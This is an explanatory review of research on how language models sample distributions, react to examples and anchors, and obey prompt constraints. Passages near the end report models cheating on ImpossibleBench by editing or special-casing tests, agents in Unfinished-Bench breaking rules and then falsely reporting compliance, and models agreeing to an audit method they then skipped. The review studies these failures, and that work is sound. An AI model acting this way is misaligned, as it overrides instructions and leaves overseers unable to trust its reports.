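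Newer models do better when they can reason explicitly about the evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of protein and told models how likely each class was and how likely each measurement was for each class. After a series of measurements, the models had to state the probability of every class. All five models were far from the correct answer without reasoning, but recent models came very close on a simple version of the task when they could reason. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported made-up simulation results until it could run code, and then came close to the correct answer.

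These are stated probabilities, though, which don't guarantee good sampling. Filbry and colleagues also found that stated probabilities often contradict one another across separate conversations. For almost every combination of model and probability rule they checked, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A thousand grading calls are separate conversations, so a model that reasons well in each may still not apply one consistent standard.

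Some evidence suggests that models learn from examples in a roughly Bayesian way. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) cites Gupta and colleagues (2025) as finding that models shown enough coin flips update their estimate of the coin's bias approximately as Bayes' rule requires. The Bayesian account seems useful for predicting what kind of information a model may take from examples, but too unreliable for calculating the resulting distribution.

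### The mix of examples

The exact numbers are hard to predict partly because models can overreact to how often each answer appears in the examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, credit an early version of this finding to Zhao and colleagues (2021, not the team that tested the 15 distributions), who found that GPT-3 leaned toward whichever label was most common in its examples.

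Ahmad and colleagues examined the effect in a model that judges other models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable, after seeing four examples of such decisions. Only the examples changed, and the judge saw the same 200 answers from each of two datasets every time. The table shows the share of answers it accepted. (Two of the example sets were evenly balanced.)

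| Share of "yes" among the examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human judges, for comparison | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three "yes" examples out of four raised the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but three "no" examples out of four didn't lower it, so the judge didn't copy the proportions in its examples. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model was already biased toward "yes", and that a majority of "no" examples had to overcome this bias first. The extra acceptances were mostly mistakes. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

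The evidence for the size of this effect is weak, because the 75% condition used only one set of four examples, and that set also had a different mix of question types. When Ahmad and colleagues used one example instead of four, "yes" examples again produced more acceptances than "no" examples, by 5 to 7 points. This result supports the direction of the effect but suggests that its size could vary a lot.

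Other tasks show a similar sensitivity. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) rearranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always the same option, such as A. This significantly changed the performance of smaller models and had some effect on larger ones. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), the accuracy of simulated answers about how people travel varied considerably with the mix of examples. The paper recommends drawing equal numbers of examples from each class.

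Equal numbers of examples for each answer make sense when the aim is to avoid pushing the model toward any answer, but they are harder to justify when the aim is a realistic spread. If most people in a region drive, a prompt with equal numbers of drivers, cyclists and bus passengers is misleading evidence about that region, and a good Bayesian would predict too many cyclists. With examples in realistic proportions, a model that exaggerates the majority would predict too many drivers. It is probably best to try both and compare the outputs with real data.

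The choice of examples also matters, even if the mix stays the same. Ahmad and colleagues ran the whole video pipeline with five different choices of a single example, and accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%. Switching between prompting methods made a smaller difference on average. An effect measured with only one example may therefore mostly reflect which example was chosen, not the effect of adding an example in general.

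### The order of examples

Reordering examples gives the model no new information about the task, so ideally the output distribution shouldn't change. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues in which reordering changed accuracy by up to 30 points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* that recent models still have this problem. They gave ten models 25 rated sentences from film reviews and asked them to rate 200 others on a five-point scale. The share of ratings that changed when the examples were rearranged ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 33% for Llama 4 Maverick.

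Moving the examples had an even larger effect on some models. Wang and colleagues put them before the sentence to be rated, after it, or half on each side, which changed 13.5% to 61.5% of the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most sensitive, and its accuracy fell 26 points when all the examples came after the sentence.

Some of these changes may be noise. Wang and colleagues attributed every change to position, but they used greedy decoding, which isn't perfectly repeatable. They did measure noise at temperature 0.7, where repeating the same prompt changed up to 16% of ratings, depending on the model. Changes to individual ratings can also cancel out. If ten sentences move from 4 to 5 and ten others from 5 to 4, the distribution stays the same. The figures therefore show that single ratings are unstable but don't directly measure how far the distribution moves.

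Using more examples may make their order matter less. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, finds that the effect of order fades quickly as examples are added. Grouping the examples by label still reduced accuracy, though, and the model tended to favor the most recent labels in the prompt. A developer with a fixed set of example essays should at least mix the high and low grades, and could shuffle the essays for each call so that no single order affects every score.

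### Numbers as anchors

People who have just seen an arbitrary number tend to give estimates close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) report in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* that irrelevant numbers in a prompt can shift models' judgments too. In Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that low and high anchors seem to act through much the same internal pathways.

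The usual test introduces one number and then asks for an estimate. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), for example, asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords before asking how many it has. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) adapts a classic experiment on the number of African countries in the United Nations and compares a model's estimates after it has seen the number 10 with its estimates after it has seen 65.

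Example essays graded 4, 7 and 9 might pull new scores toward those numbers, and "at most 10" might pull them toward 10. Unlike an arbitrary number, though, the example grades are evidence about the grading standard, so a model that moves toward them may be reasoning correctly. To test whether the model is learning the standard or just following the numbers, a developer could replace the essay graded 9 with a weaker one that deserves a 3. If both grades follow the same standard, a model that has learned it should score new essays about the same as before. A large fall in scores would suggest that the model was following the numbers. A simpler check is to add an irrelevant number, such as a file number, and see whether the scores move.

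### Supplying the randomness from outside

The most reliable remedy for poor sampling is to give the model a random number. Gu and colleagues put a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a sample from a named distribution. In one case the number was 0.639 and the options were seven colors. Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 was in the fifth, and answered with the fifth color, purple. The same method would work for $g$ in the essay example. Scores 2 and 4 cover the range up to 0.375, and 6 covers 0.375 to 0.75, so 0.639 gives a 6.

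With this help, which reduced the task to ordinary arithmetic, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniform digits, and those with at least 8 billion passed for the Gaussian. The random number has to come from outside the model, because models that made up their own seed (the starting value for a random-number generator) also produced some seeds more often than others.

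A model can also get outside randomness by running code, but this can fail. Gemini models wrote correct code to draw a random number, but the system that ran it kept returning the same few values, apparently because it started from the same seed each time. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reliably followed the instruction, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left the line out.

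### Rejection sampling in words

Xiao and colleagues found another way to use outside randomness. Ordinary code flips a fair coin to propose a 0 or a 1. The model reads the target distribution, the proposal distribution and the proposed value, then decides whether to accept the value. If the model rejects it, the code proposes another. This is a version of rejection sampling in which the acceptance decision is also partly random.

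Suppose the target is a 1 with probability 0.7. The model should always accept a 1 and accept a 0 three times out of seven, since that produces 1s and 0s in the ratio 7:3. The general rule is to accept a value $x$ with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the target, $Q$ is the proposal distribution and $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$, here 1.4.

Xiao and colleagues asked four models to produce 1s with a given probability. They tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 samples for each. When Llama 3.1 70B generated samples directly, its share of 1s missed the target by about 20 percentage points on average. When it instead decided whether to accept proposed values, the average error fell to about 6 points. Across the four models, this method cut the error by more than half in most comparisons.

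The model still has to make a random decision, but some of the randomness now comes from the coin, so the model's bias has less effect. In the example above, suppose the model accepts 0s 53% of the time instead of 43%. The final share of 1s is then 65% instead of 70%, so a 10-point error in the decision shifts the result by only about 5 points. The benefit shrinks to almost nothing as the target approaches 0% or 100%.

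The wording of the prompt explains part of the improvement. When the code always proposed a 1, which removed the coin's randomness, the average error was still only about 12 points. Wording also affected direct sampling, where Llama was off by about 25 points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by about 12 when it gave both probabilities. The best wording varied by model, so a phrase that works for one may not work for another.

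### Training a model to sample

Outside randomness is easy to use when the developer can write the distribution down, but then ordinary code can usually draw the sample without a language model. Outside randomness is much harder to use for a request such as "tell me a random city", where nobody has listed the options and their probabilities. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tried to improve the model itself. They trained 12 models, with roughly 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to sample from 24 families of mathematical distributions, and then tested them on 12 other families.

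One version of the training gives the model a target probability for every token. For the essay scores under $g$, the target for a first digit of 1 would be 0.0625, so the model would learn to adjust the first digit as $g$ requires. The other version trains the model on many samples from the distribution. Both worked about equally well, typically reducing the sampling error on new distributions by a factor of two to four.

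The training method also involves some clamping. Many distributions have no upper or lower limit, so Baldelli and colleagues cut off the extremes and added their probability to the outermost values that remained. They acknowledge that this can distort distributions in which extreme values are common.

The training also changed answers to requests that had nothing to do with mathematics. Baldelli and colleagues asked each model 100 times for a random city, animal, food and so on. With the first version of the training, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49%. The share rose for eight of the 12 models, but for Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 36% to 19%. The clearest harm was to arithmetic word problems, where scores tended to fall. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers made the models less likely to reason at length.

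Training sometimes improved the spread of outputs but made models follow the required format less often. When asked to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer in a random position, GPT-OSS 20B distributed the positions much more evenly after the first version of the training, but far fewer of its outputs were valid multiple-choice questions.

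## How often are constraints in a prompt obeyed?

Models nearly always obey a single simple limit, such as a request for a number from 1 to 10. They obey much less often when a prompt contains many rules, as with the portfolio caps in BiasMix-Finance, or when a rule makes the task harder to finish.

### Programs, judges and two pass rates

A program can check any rule that comes down to counting or matching text, and it gives the same result every time it checks the same answer. For example, checking "The score must be at most 10" takes one comparison. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), has 25 types of rule like this, such as a minimum number of words.

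No program can reliably tell whether an answer sounds like a tour guide or stays on topic, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge, and it can make mistakes. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested possible judges on answers that other models had written either to satisfy a rule or to break it. The judge they chose, GPT-OSS 120B, recognized 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers.

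Judges can also be too lenient, especially when there are many rules. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an experiment in which Harada and colleagues gave models ten rules at once. A judge rated 65.7% of the answers as satisfying all ten, but a program found that only 21.3% did. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) finds that judges shown a list of 57 rules from OpenAI's specification for how its models should behave reported violations of a given rule less often than judges shown only that rule.

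Once every rule has a verdict, there are two ways to add them up. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual rules that the answers satisfy, and the all-constraints pass rate is the share of answers that satisfy every rule. If a prompt has ten rules and the model keeps each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it keeps all ten with probability

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

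If a model keeps each of ten rules 98% of the time and breaks them independently, about 82% of its answers will follow all ten. This is close to the worst case of 80%, which occurs when the model never breaks two rules in the same answer. In the best case, 98% of answers follow every rule because the model always breaks all ten together. To reach 98% with independent failures, it would have to keep each rule about 99.8% of the time.

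For a single prompt, the fraction of outputs that satisfy every constraint is the prompted model's acceptance rate $Z'$. If failures are independent, the disobedience term $-\log Z'$ is a sum of one term per rule. A rule obeyed 98% of the time adds 0.020 nats, so ten such rules add 0.20 nats.

### From one rule to twelve

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how both rates change as rules accumulate. Her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of rule, all of which a program can check. These include writing an exact number of paragraphs, making sentences steadily longer, using required words and avoiding banned letters. One sample prompt is for an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e". Vasileva used software to combine compatible rules into thousands of prompts, each with 1 to 12 rules, and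 ran them on 15 models.

With $k$ rules in the prompt, the average per-constraint pass rate closely followed

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

Each added rule therefore reduced the average to 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight rules, and it then predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

As the number of rules grew, the rate at which models kept all of them fell much faster than the rate at which they kept a given one. With eight rules, models kept a given rule about 41% of the time but kept all eight only 5.7% of the time. They kept every rule less than 4% of the time with nine rules and less than 2% with eleven.

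The models varied widely in how often they obeyed the rules. The table shows some of them, with both rates averaged over all the prompts. The last column gives the smallest number of rules at which a model obeyed them all less than half the time.

| Model | Per-constraint | All-constraints | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 rules |
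| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 rules |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 rule |

Twelve of the 15 models were below half with three rules or fewer.

### Why a slow decline becomes a collapse

The collapse does not seem to come from rules that interfere with each other, so a better choice of rules probably would not prevent it. Vasileva measured how often pairs of rules failed together, using the phi coefficient, which is 0 for two independent failures and 1 for two that always coincide. It averaged only 0.067 over 601 pairs, and one pair had a negative value. The highest values, around 0.5, belonged to rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also tends to fail a rule about the first letter of each sentence.

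The chance that a model obeys every rule in a prompt collapses as rules are added, mostly because of multiplication. If its failures on different rules are roughly independent, that chance is about the product of its chances of obeying each rule, however the rules are selected.

The failures can't be fully independent across the whole dataset, though. If they were, a 41% pass rate on each rule would mean satisfying all eight about 0.08% of the time, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva observed. Averaging over very different models probably explains much of the gap. If one model keeps each rule 80% of the time and another 2%, their average is 41%, but the first satisfies all eight rules 17% of the time and the second almost never does, so the pair averages about 8%. Mixing easy and hard prompts has the same effect. For someone using one model, that model's own pass rates are much more useful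 than the pooled formula.

Some failures also had little to do with the rules. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible tasks they failed. Other models used up their token limit on reasoning before finishing the essay. When Vasileva raised Claude Opus 4.7's limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, the model went from tenth place to second. A refusal or a cut-off answer tends to break many rules at once, which makes a model's failures less independent and its per-constraint rate harder to interpret.

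### Near misses and empty compliance

Models most often broke rules that require counting or keeping track of the whole text. They wrote the exact number of paragraphs requested in 40% of cases on average, but included the required words in 80%. When Vasileva added more rules to the prompt, compliance also fell twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about words.

Many of the failed answers came close to passing. On a rule about the number of different words in an answer, models averaged 78.6% with partial credit, but only 28.4% of the answers passed. A developer who can accept 48 words instead of 50 should expect much better results than the pass rates suggest.

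However, some answers passed the test without giving the user anything useful. When a rule required code blocks, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty ones.

### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing. It made essentially no difference to the decline compared with runs that had the same output token limit but no such instruction, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse.

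Showing a model its own answer and asking it to check and revise helped some models. The all-constraints pass rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but it didn't change for Claude Opus 4.7.

Generating five answers and counting a success if any of them passed helped more, but much less than it would have if the attempts were independent. With independent attempts, a model with a 30% chance of passing would have an 83% chance of passing at least once in five. For the three models in this test, independent attempts would have added at most 51 to 54 percentage points, but the actual gain was 22 to 24. The five texts were nearly always different, but the models kept making the same mistakes.

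Rejection sampling from a prompted model is inefficient when only 5.7% of answers satisfy all the constraints. If every prompt had the same chance of success, it would take about 18 draws on average to get an accepted answer. The actual average must be higher because some prompts fail almost every time.

### Unusual rules and ordinary requests

Few users want palindromes or sentences of steadily increasing length, and Vasileva describes twelve rules as a stress test. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that is closer to ordinary use in some respects. In most of its tasks, a user adds requirements over several turns, and the final answer has to satisfy all of them. The benchmark has 1,245 tasks with one to three rules that a program can check, and another 1,471 with semantic requirements, such as keeping up a persona, most of which are assessed by judges. Xu and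 colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had solved it at least once in eight attempts, so impossible combinations of requirements can't explain the failures.

On the program-checked tasks, the 14 models passed 25.1% on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4%. On the semantic tasks, the models met 90.6% of the individual requirements.

The kind of rule explains much of this difference. The program-checked rules come from a benchmark called IFBench and include placing a keyword at an exact position in the text. Models satisfied only 37.5% of these rules, counted individually. Semantic requirements are closer to what users normally ask for, and presumably to what developers train models to do. Lenient judging may also account for some of the gap. When Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same answers, a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average depending on the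 judge, although the ranking of models hardly changed.

Even a 90.6% rate per requirement leaves many answers that miss at least one, because the semantic tasks had 6.8 requirements on average. The models met every requirement in 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks. Tasks with 15 to 20 requirements had an average pass rate of 28.3%.

On the program-checked tasks, the pass rate fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each extra rule multiplied it by about 0.61. The per-constraint rate stayed between 33% and 40% and did not fall. This differs from Vasileva's result, where each rule also became harder to keep as more were added. Three rules may be too few to show that effect. The filter probably also contributed to the difference, since it removed the combinations that the strong model could never solve.

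Reasoning before the answer raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. GPT-OSS 120B passed 12.7% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 23.1% at its highest. Reasoning gives a model room to draft and check its answer as well as plan it, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Vasileva's result on planning. Reasoning also increased the Qwen models' output from about 700 tokens per answer to between 5,300 and 6,100.

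### Dozens of rules

Developers sometimes put far more than twelve rules in a system prompt. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a range for the word count, a fixed number of paragraphs, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. Each percentage in the table is the share of 160 answers that satisfied every rule.

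| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 or more rules, no model produced a single flawless answer.

These models followed ten rules far better than Vasileva's did, mainly because most of the rules they were given were much easier. The number of rules a model can follow therefore depends on how hard the rules are.

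Success rates in this table fall faster than they would if each rule failed independently at a constant rate. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of answers, which implies that it kept each rule about 99.4% of the time if failures are independent. At that rate, it would follow all 40 rules in 77% of answers and all 80 in 60%. It actually followed all 40 in 23.8%, which implies a rate of about 96.5% per rule, even though a larger share of those rules were easy. One possible reason is that dozens of required words have to fit into an essay of limited length.

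Eliav also tested presenting the rules as bullet points, plain lines, prose and tables. The format made little consistent difference, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables, often returning a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two others and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

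Kutomanov tried to measure how many rules a model can follow at once, with the difficulty of each rule held constant. Each rule replaced one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules were unrelated and a program could determine the correct word at every position. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow 18 or 19. At a 95% success rate per replacement, a text with a hundred replacements would almost never be flawless.

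*LIFT* (2026) tests documents in which different sections have their own rules. Adding rules to the rest of the document lowered GPT-5.5's score on a section by only 1.5% per step and barely affected Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3. The smaller GPT-5 nano lost 5.5% per step. A strong model may therefore handle a long list of rules if only a few apply at any one point, but the same models had no such advantage when all the rules applied everywhere.

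### Do models forget rules in long conversations?

Xu and colleagues found that conversation length, between four and ten turns, had no effect on how often models obeyed a rule. Models obeyed a rule from the opening message as often as one from the last. Several other studies have found that models obey rules less often as conversations get longer.

Canaverde and colleagues simulated conversations of 50 turns, using rules extracted from real chats. When the user gave one rule at the start and never changed it, the share of compliant answers fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added rules over time, up to a total of three, it fell by 63%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compliance fell by up to 12% in the simpler conversations and 40% when rules accumulated. Replacing an old rule with a new one restored compliance to its initial level, but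 it then dropped faster than before.

Conversation length can't fully explain the disagreement. *StateWise* (2026), which trains models to track changing rules, reports that before this training, the rate at which a model kept following its rules fell from 0.887 in the first turn to 0.653 in the eighth. Xu and colleagues saw no decline in conversations of that length.

The design of the tests may matter more. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, a strong model had written the earlier replies, and the tested model wrote only the last one. In Canaverde and colleagues' conversations, each model wrote every reply, so after its first violation the prompt contained an example of it breaking the rule. Since models imitate examples, one violation could lead to more, though neither study tested this explanation. The models also differed, as most of those in the 50-turn test were open models that are smaller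 or older than the leading ones.

Other studies added rules as the conversation went on, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of having more rules. In one that Kutomanov summarizes, the share of rules that models followed fell from 81% in the first turn to 64% in the twentieth, by which point up to six rules applied. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 percentage points on average. So part of the problem was the difficulty of finding rules scattered through the conversation, which a developer can easily fix by repeating them.

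### Newer models

The strongest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Vasileva's study, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Xu and colleagues'. Neither these studies nor Eliav's tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may well do better. On Vasileva's benchmark, the share of responses that met all constraints rose from 18.8% for GPT-5.2 to 64.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. But Xu and colleagues found almost no improvement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

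The most current scores are for IFBench, the source of Xu and colleagues' program-checked rules. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranks Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Most IFBench prompts are single messages with one or two rules, so these scores don't apply to longer lists of rules. In Xu and colleagues' tests, seven open models scored about half as high on the multi-turn tasks as on IFBench.

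### Instructions about how to do the work

Some instructions are about the method rather than the answer. An auditor might want an AI system to open 50 files one at a time, because a batch summary could miss something. Clamping can't enforce this, since the final report may look the same either way.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested such instructions by comparing models' promises with logs of their actions. In 60 sessions across six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, no model followed the instructed method. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method in all ten of its sessions but processed the files in a batch each time.

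The zero applies only to the default wording, which Shin summarizes as "check these files". When the prompt explicitly added "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of cases, but Llama 3.3 70B complied in only 10% and GPT-4o in none. Mentioning a next-day deadline raised compliance in every model, and to 100% in three of them. A deadline is not an obvious reason to be more thorough, so the models seem to have been very sensitive to wording in general. A single correction after the fact also worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

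Compliance also depended on the task. When the instructions required a reason for each decision, the models recorded one 97% of the time. But when they had to find and mask personal data before analyzing it, they followed that order only 4% of the time, even without a batch tool available. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards the text a model writes, which would favor written reasons over careful procedure. The results fit that explanation but don't test it directly, and all six models are now old.

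Reading the model's report is a poor way to check its method. Nine people who saw only the text tried to identify the sessions in which the model had followed the instructions, and by majority vote they identified none of the 15. Programs that read the log were at least 95% accurate.

### When a prohibition blocks the task

The rules discussed so far mostly made tasks harder, but not impossible. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may be unable to finish its task without breaking a rule. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately created this conflict by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so that any program that passed had to violate the specification. The prompt told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any that were flawed.

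On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected value in the tests was wrong and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Models sometimes edited the tests despite the instruction "do not modify the tests". They also wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected result, which obeys the instruction but defeats its purpose.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated on simpler, self-contained problems. All four versions included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest version, which also told it to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time with the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was flawed and not to tailor the code to the tests. With the strictest version, o3, an older OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time. Strict wording helped much less on the real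 software projects, where it lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting models end the task by flagging it for a human worked better there. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero without relying on the models to obey, but it also hurt performance on normal tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss in performance, but the models could still write code aimed at particular tests.

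All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models, all open, in simulated workplaces. In each of 97 scenarios, an agent could finish its assignment only by breaking a rule, for example by paying out a grant that had only one of its two required signatures. The right choice was to stop and report the problem. In one version the user stated the rule in the request, and in another the agent had to read it in an internal document. In some runs, the agent was also told to finish the task and was prompted to continue whenever it stopped. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent broke the rule.

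| Where the rule was | Normal run | Pushed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents broke a rule in a document, they had usually seen it. Among the violations under pressure to finish, 98.3% came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample of 98 of these, the agent had written down the rule in its own reasoning in 87. The user's request and a rule the agent reads in a document are both part of its input, so both are prompt constraints, but the models gave them very different weight.

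The averages combine two distinct groups of models. Without pressure to finish, six models broke rules placed in documents in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. These rates apply only when a rule conflicts with the goal, and they would be much lower over all of an agent's work. When a developer faces such a conflict, the choice of model matters even more than where the rule is placed.

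Agents' own reports often didn't reveal the violations. Lee and colleagues examined up to 20 violations per model, and in 12 of Gemma 4 26B's 20, the model had reported that it complied. In one case, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, which sent an email notification to 6,412 people, and then described the update as a draft awaiting approval.

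## Why do prompt constraints fail, and prohibitions in particular?

A prompt constraint can fail because an instruction changes the odds of each next token without ruling any token out. Softmax gives even the lowest-scoring token a positive probability. Suppose a forbidden token has a probability of 0.50, and an instruction lowers its score by 5 while leaving the other scores alone. At temperature 1, the token's odds fall by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and its probability falls to 0.007, so the model would still produce it about once in 150 attempts.

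Unlike token masking, a prompt can't set a forbidden token's probability to zero. Some common sampling settings discard the least likely tokens at each step, which can remove the forbidden token if its remaining probability is small. But this filtering depends only on probability, so a forbidden token that is still fairly likely stays in.

### How small risks add up

If the chance of a violation is $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ tokens, the chance of at least one violation is

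$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

If each token has a one in a thousand risk of breaking the constraint, the risk of at least one violation is 1% for a 10-token answer, 39% for 500 tokens and 86% for 2,000. Keeping the total risk for 2,000 tokens below 1% would require a risk per token of about one in 200,000. The disobedience term $-\log Z'$ is roughly $n\varepsilon$ here, so it doubles when the length of the text doubles.

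In real text, the risk of producing a forbidden word varies from one point to the next. "Paris" is far more likely after "The capital of France is" than after "Add the onions and". The total risk therefore depends mostly on how often the text reaches a point where the forbidden word would be natural.

### When the forbidden word is the natural answer

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested a prohibition on 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious answer, such as "Spill the ___" (beans). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to reply with one word. One version of each prompt also told it not to use the obvious word.

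Rana defines "semantic pressure", or $P_0$, as the probability that the answer starts with the forbidden word when the prompt doesn't prohibit it. This includes all capitalizations of the word but only the whole word, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". For one-word answers, $P_0$ is $1 - Z$, the share of the original distribution that the rule forbids.

The model answered each prohibited prompt 16 times, and violations rose with pressure:

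| Pressure, $P_0$ | Below 0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the forbidden word | 5% | 14% | 21% | 22% | 44% |

So the prohibition was least reliable where the model most needed it. These are averages, and individual prompts varied widely around them.

Rana then called a prompt a failure if the model's greedy answer contained the forbidden word. At pressures of 0.8 or more, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because the word is unlikely to be the greedy answer unless its probability stays high. But the gap is large enough to show that most failures weren't near misses. In failures, the word's probability still averaged above 0.6 after the prohibition.

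### Inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B processes text through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana estimated what the model would answer if it stopped after each one. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until about layer 22. At high pressure it then climbed above 0.9 when the prompt had no prohibition. With the prohibition, it ended at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. (These figures cover only the word's first token, which an allowed answer can share.)

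Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. In the last layer, the feed-forward network added more to the forbidden word's score in high-pressure failures than in successes (12.4 points versus 9.7), and attention subtracted less (0.8 points versus 1.2).

Attention measurements did not support the explanation that the model fails because it overlooks the negation. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Rana added the comparison with successes in a corrected version of the paper, after finding errors in the first and rerunning every experiment.

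To test what caused the failures, Rana used activation patching. While the model processed a prompt with the prohibition, Rana replaced its internal state at one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with the state from a run without the prohibition. Swaps up to layer 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. When the prohibition had worked, a swap at layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, so the late layers had been suppressing the word. When the prohibition had failed, swaps from layer 20 onward lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the prohibition had been making the word more likely.

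That last result probably overstates how often prohibitions backfire. The test used equal numbers of failures from each pressure level, so only a fifth of them were high-pressure cases, compared with 70% of all failures. A swap after the final layer also proves little, because the model computes its prediction directly from that state and the swap just restores the other run's prediction.

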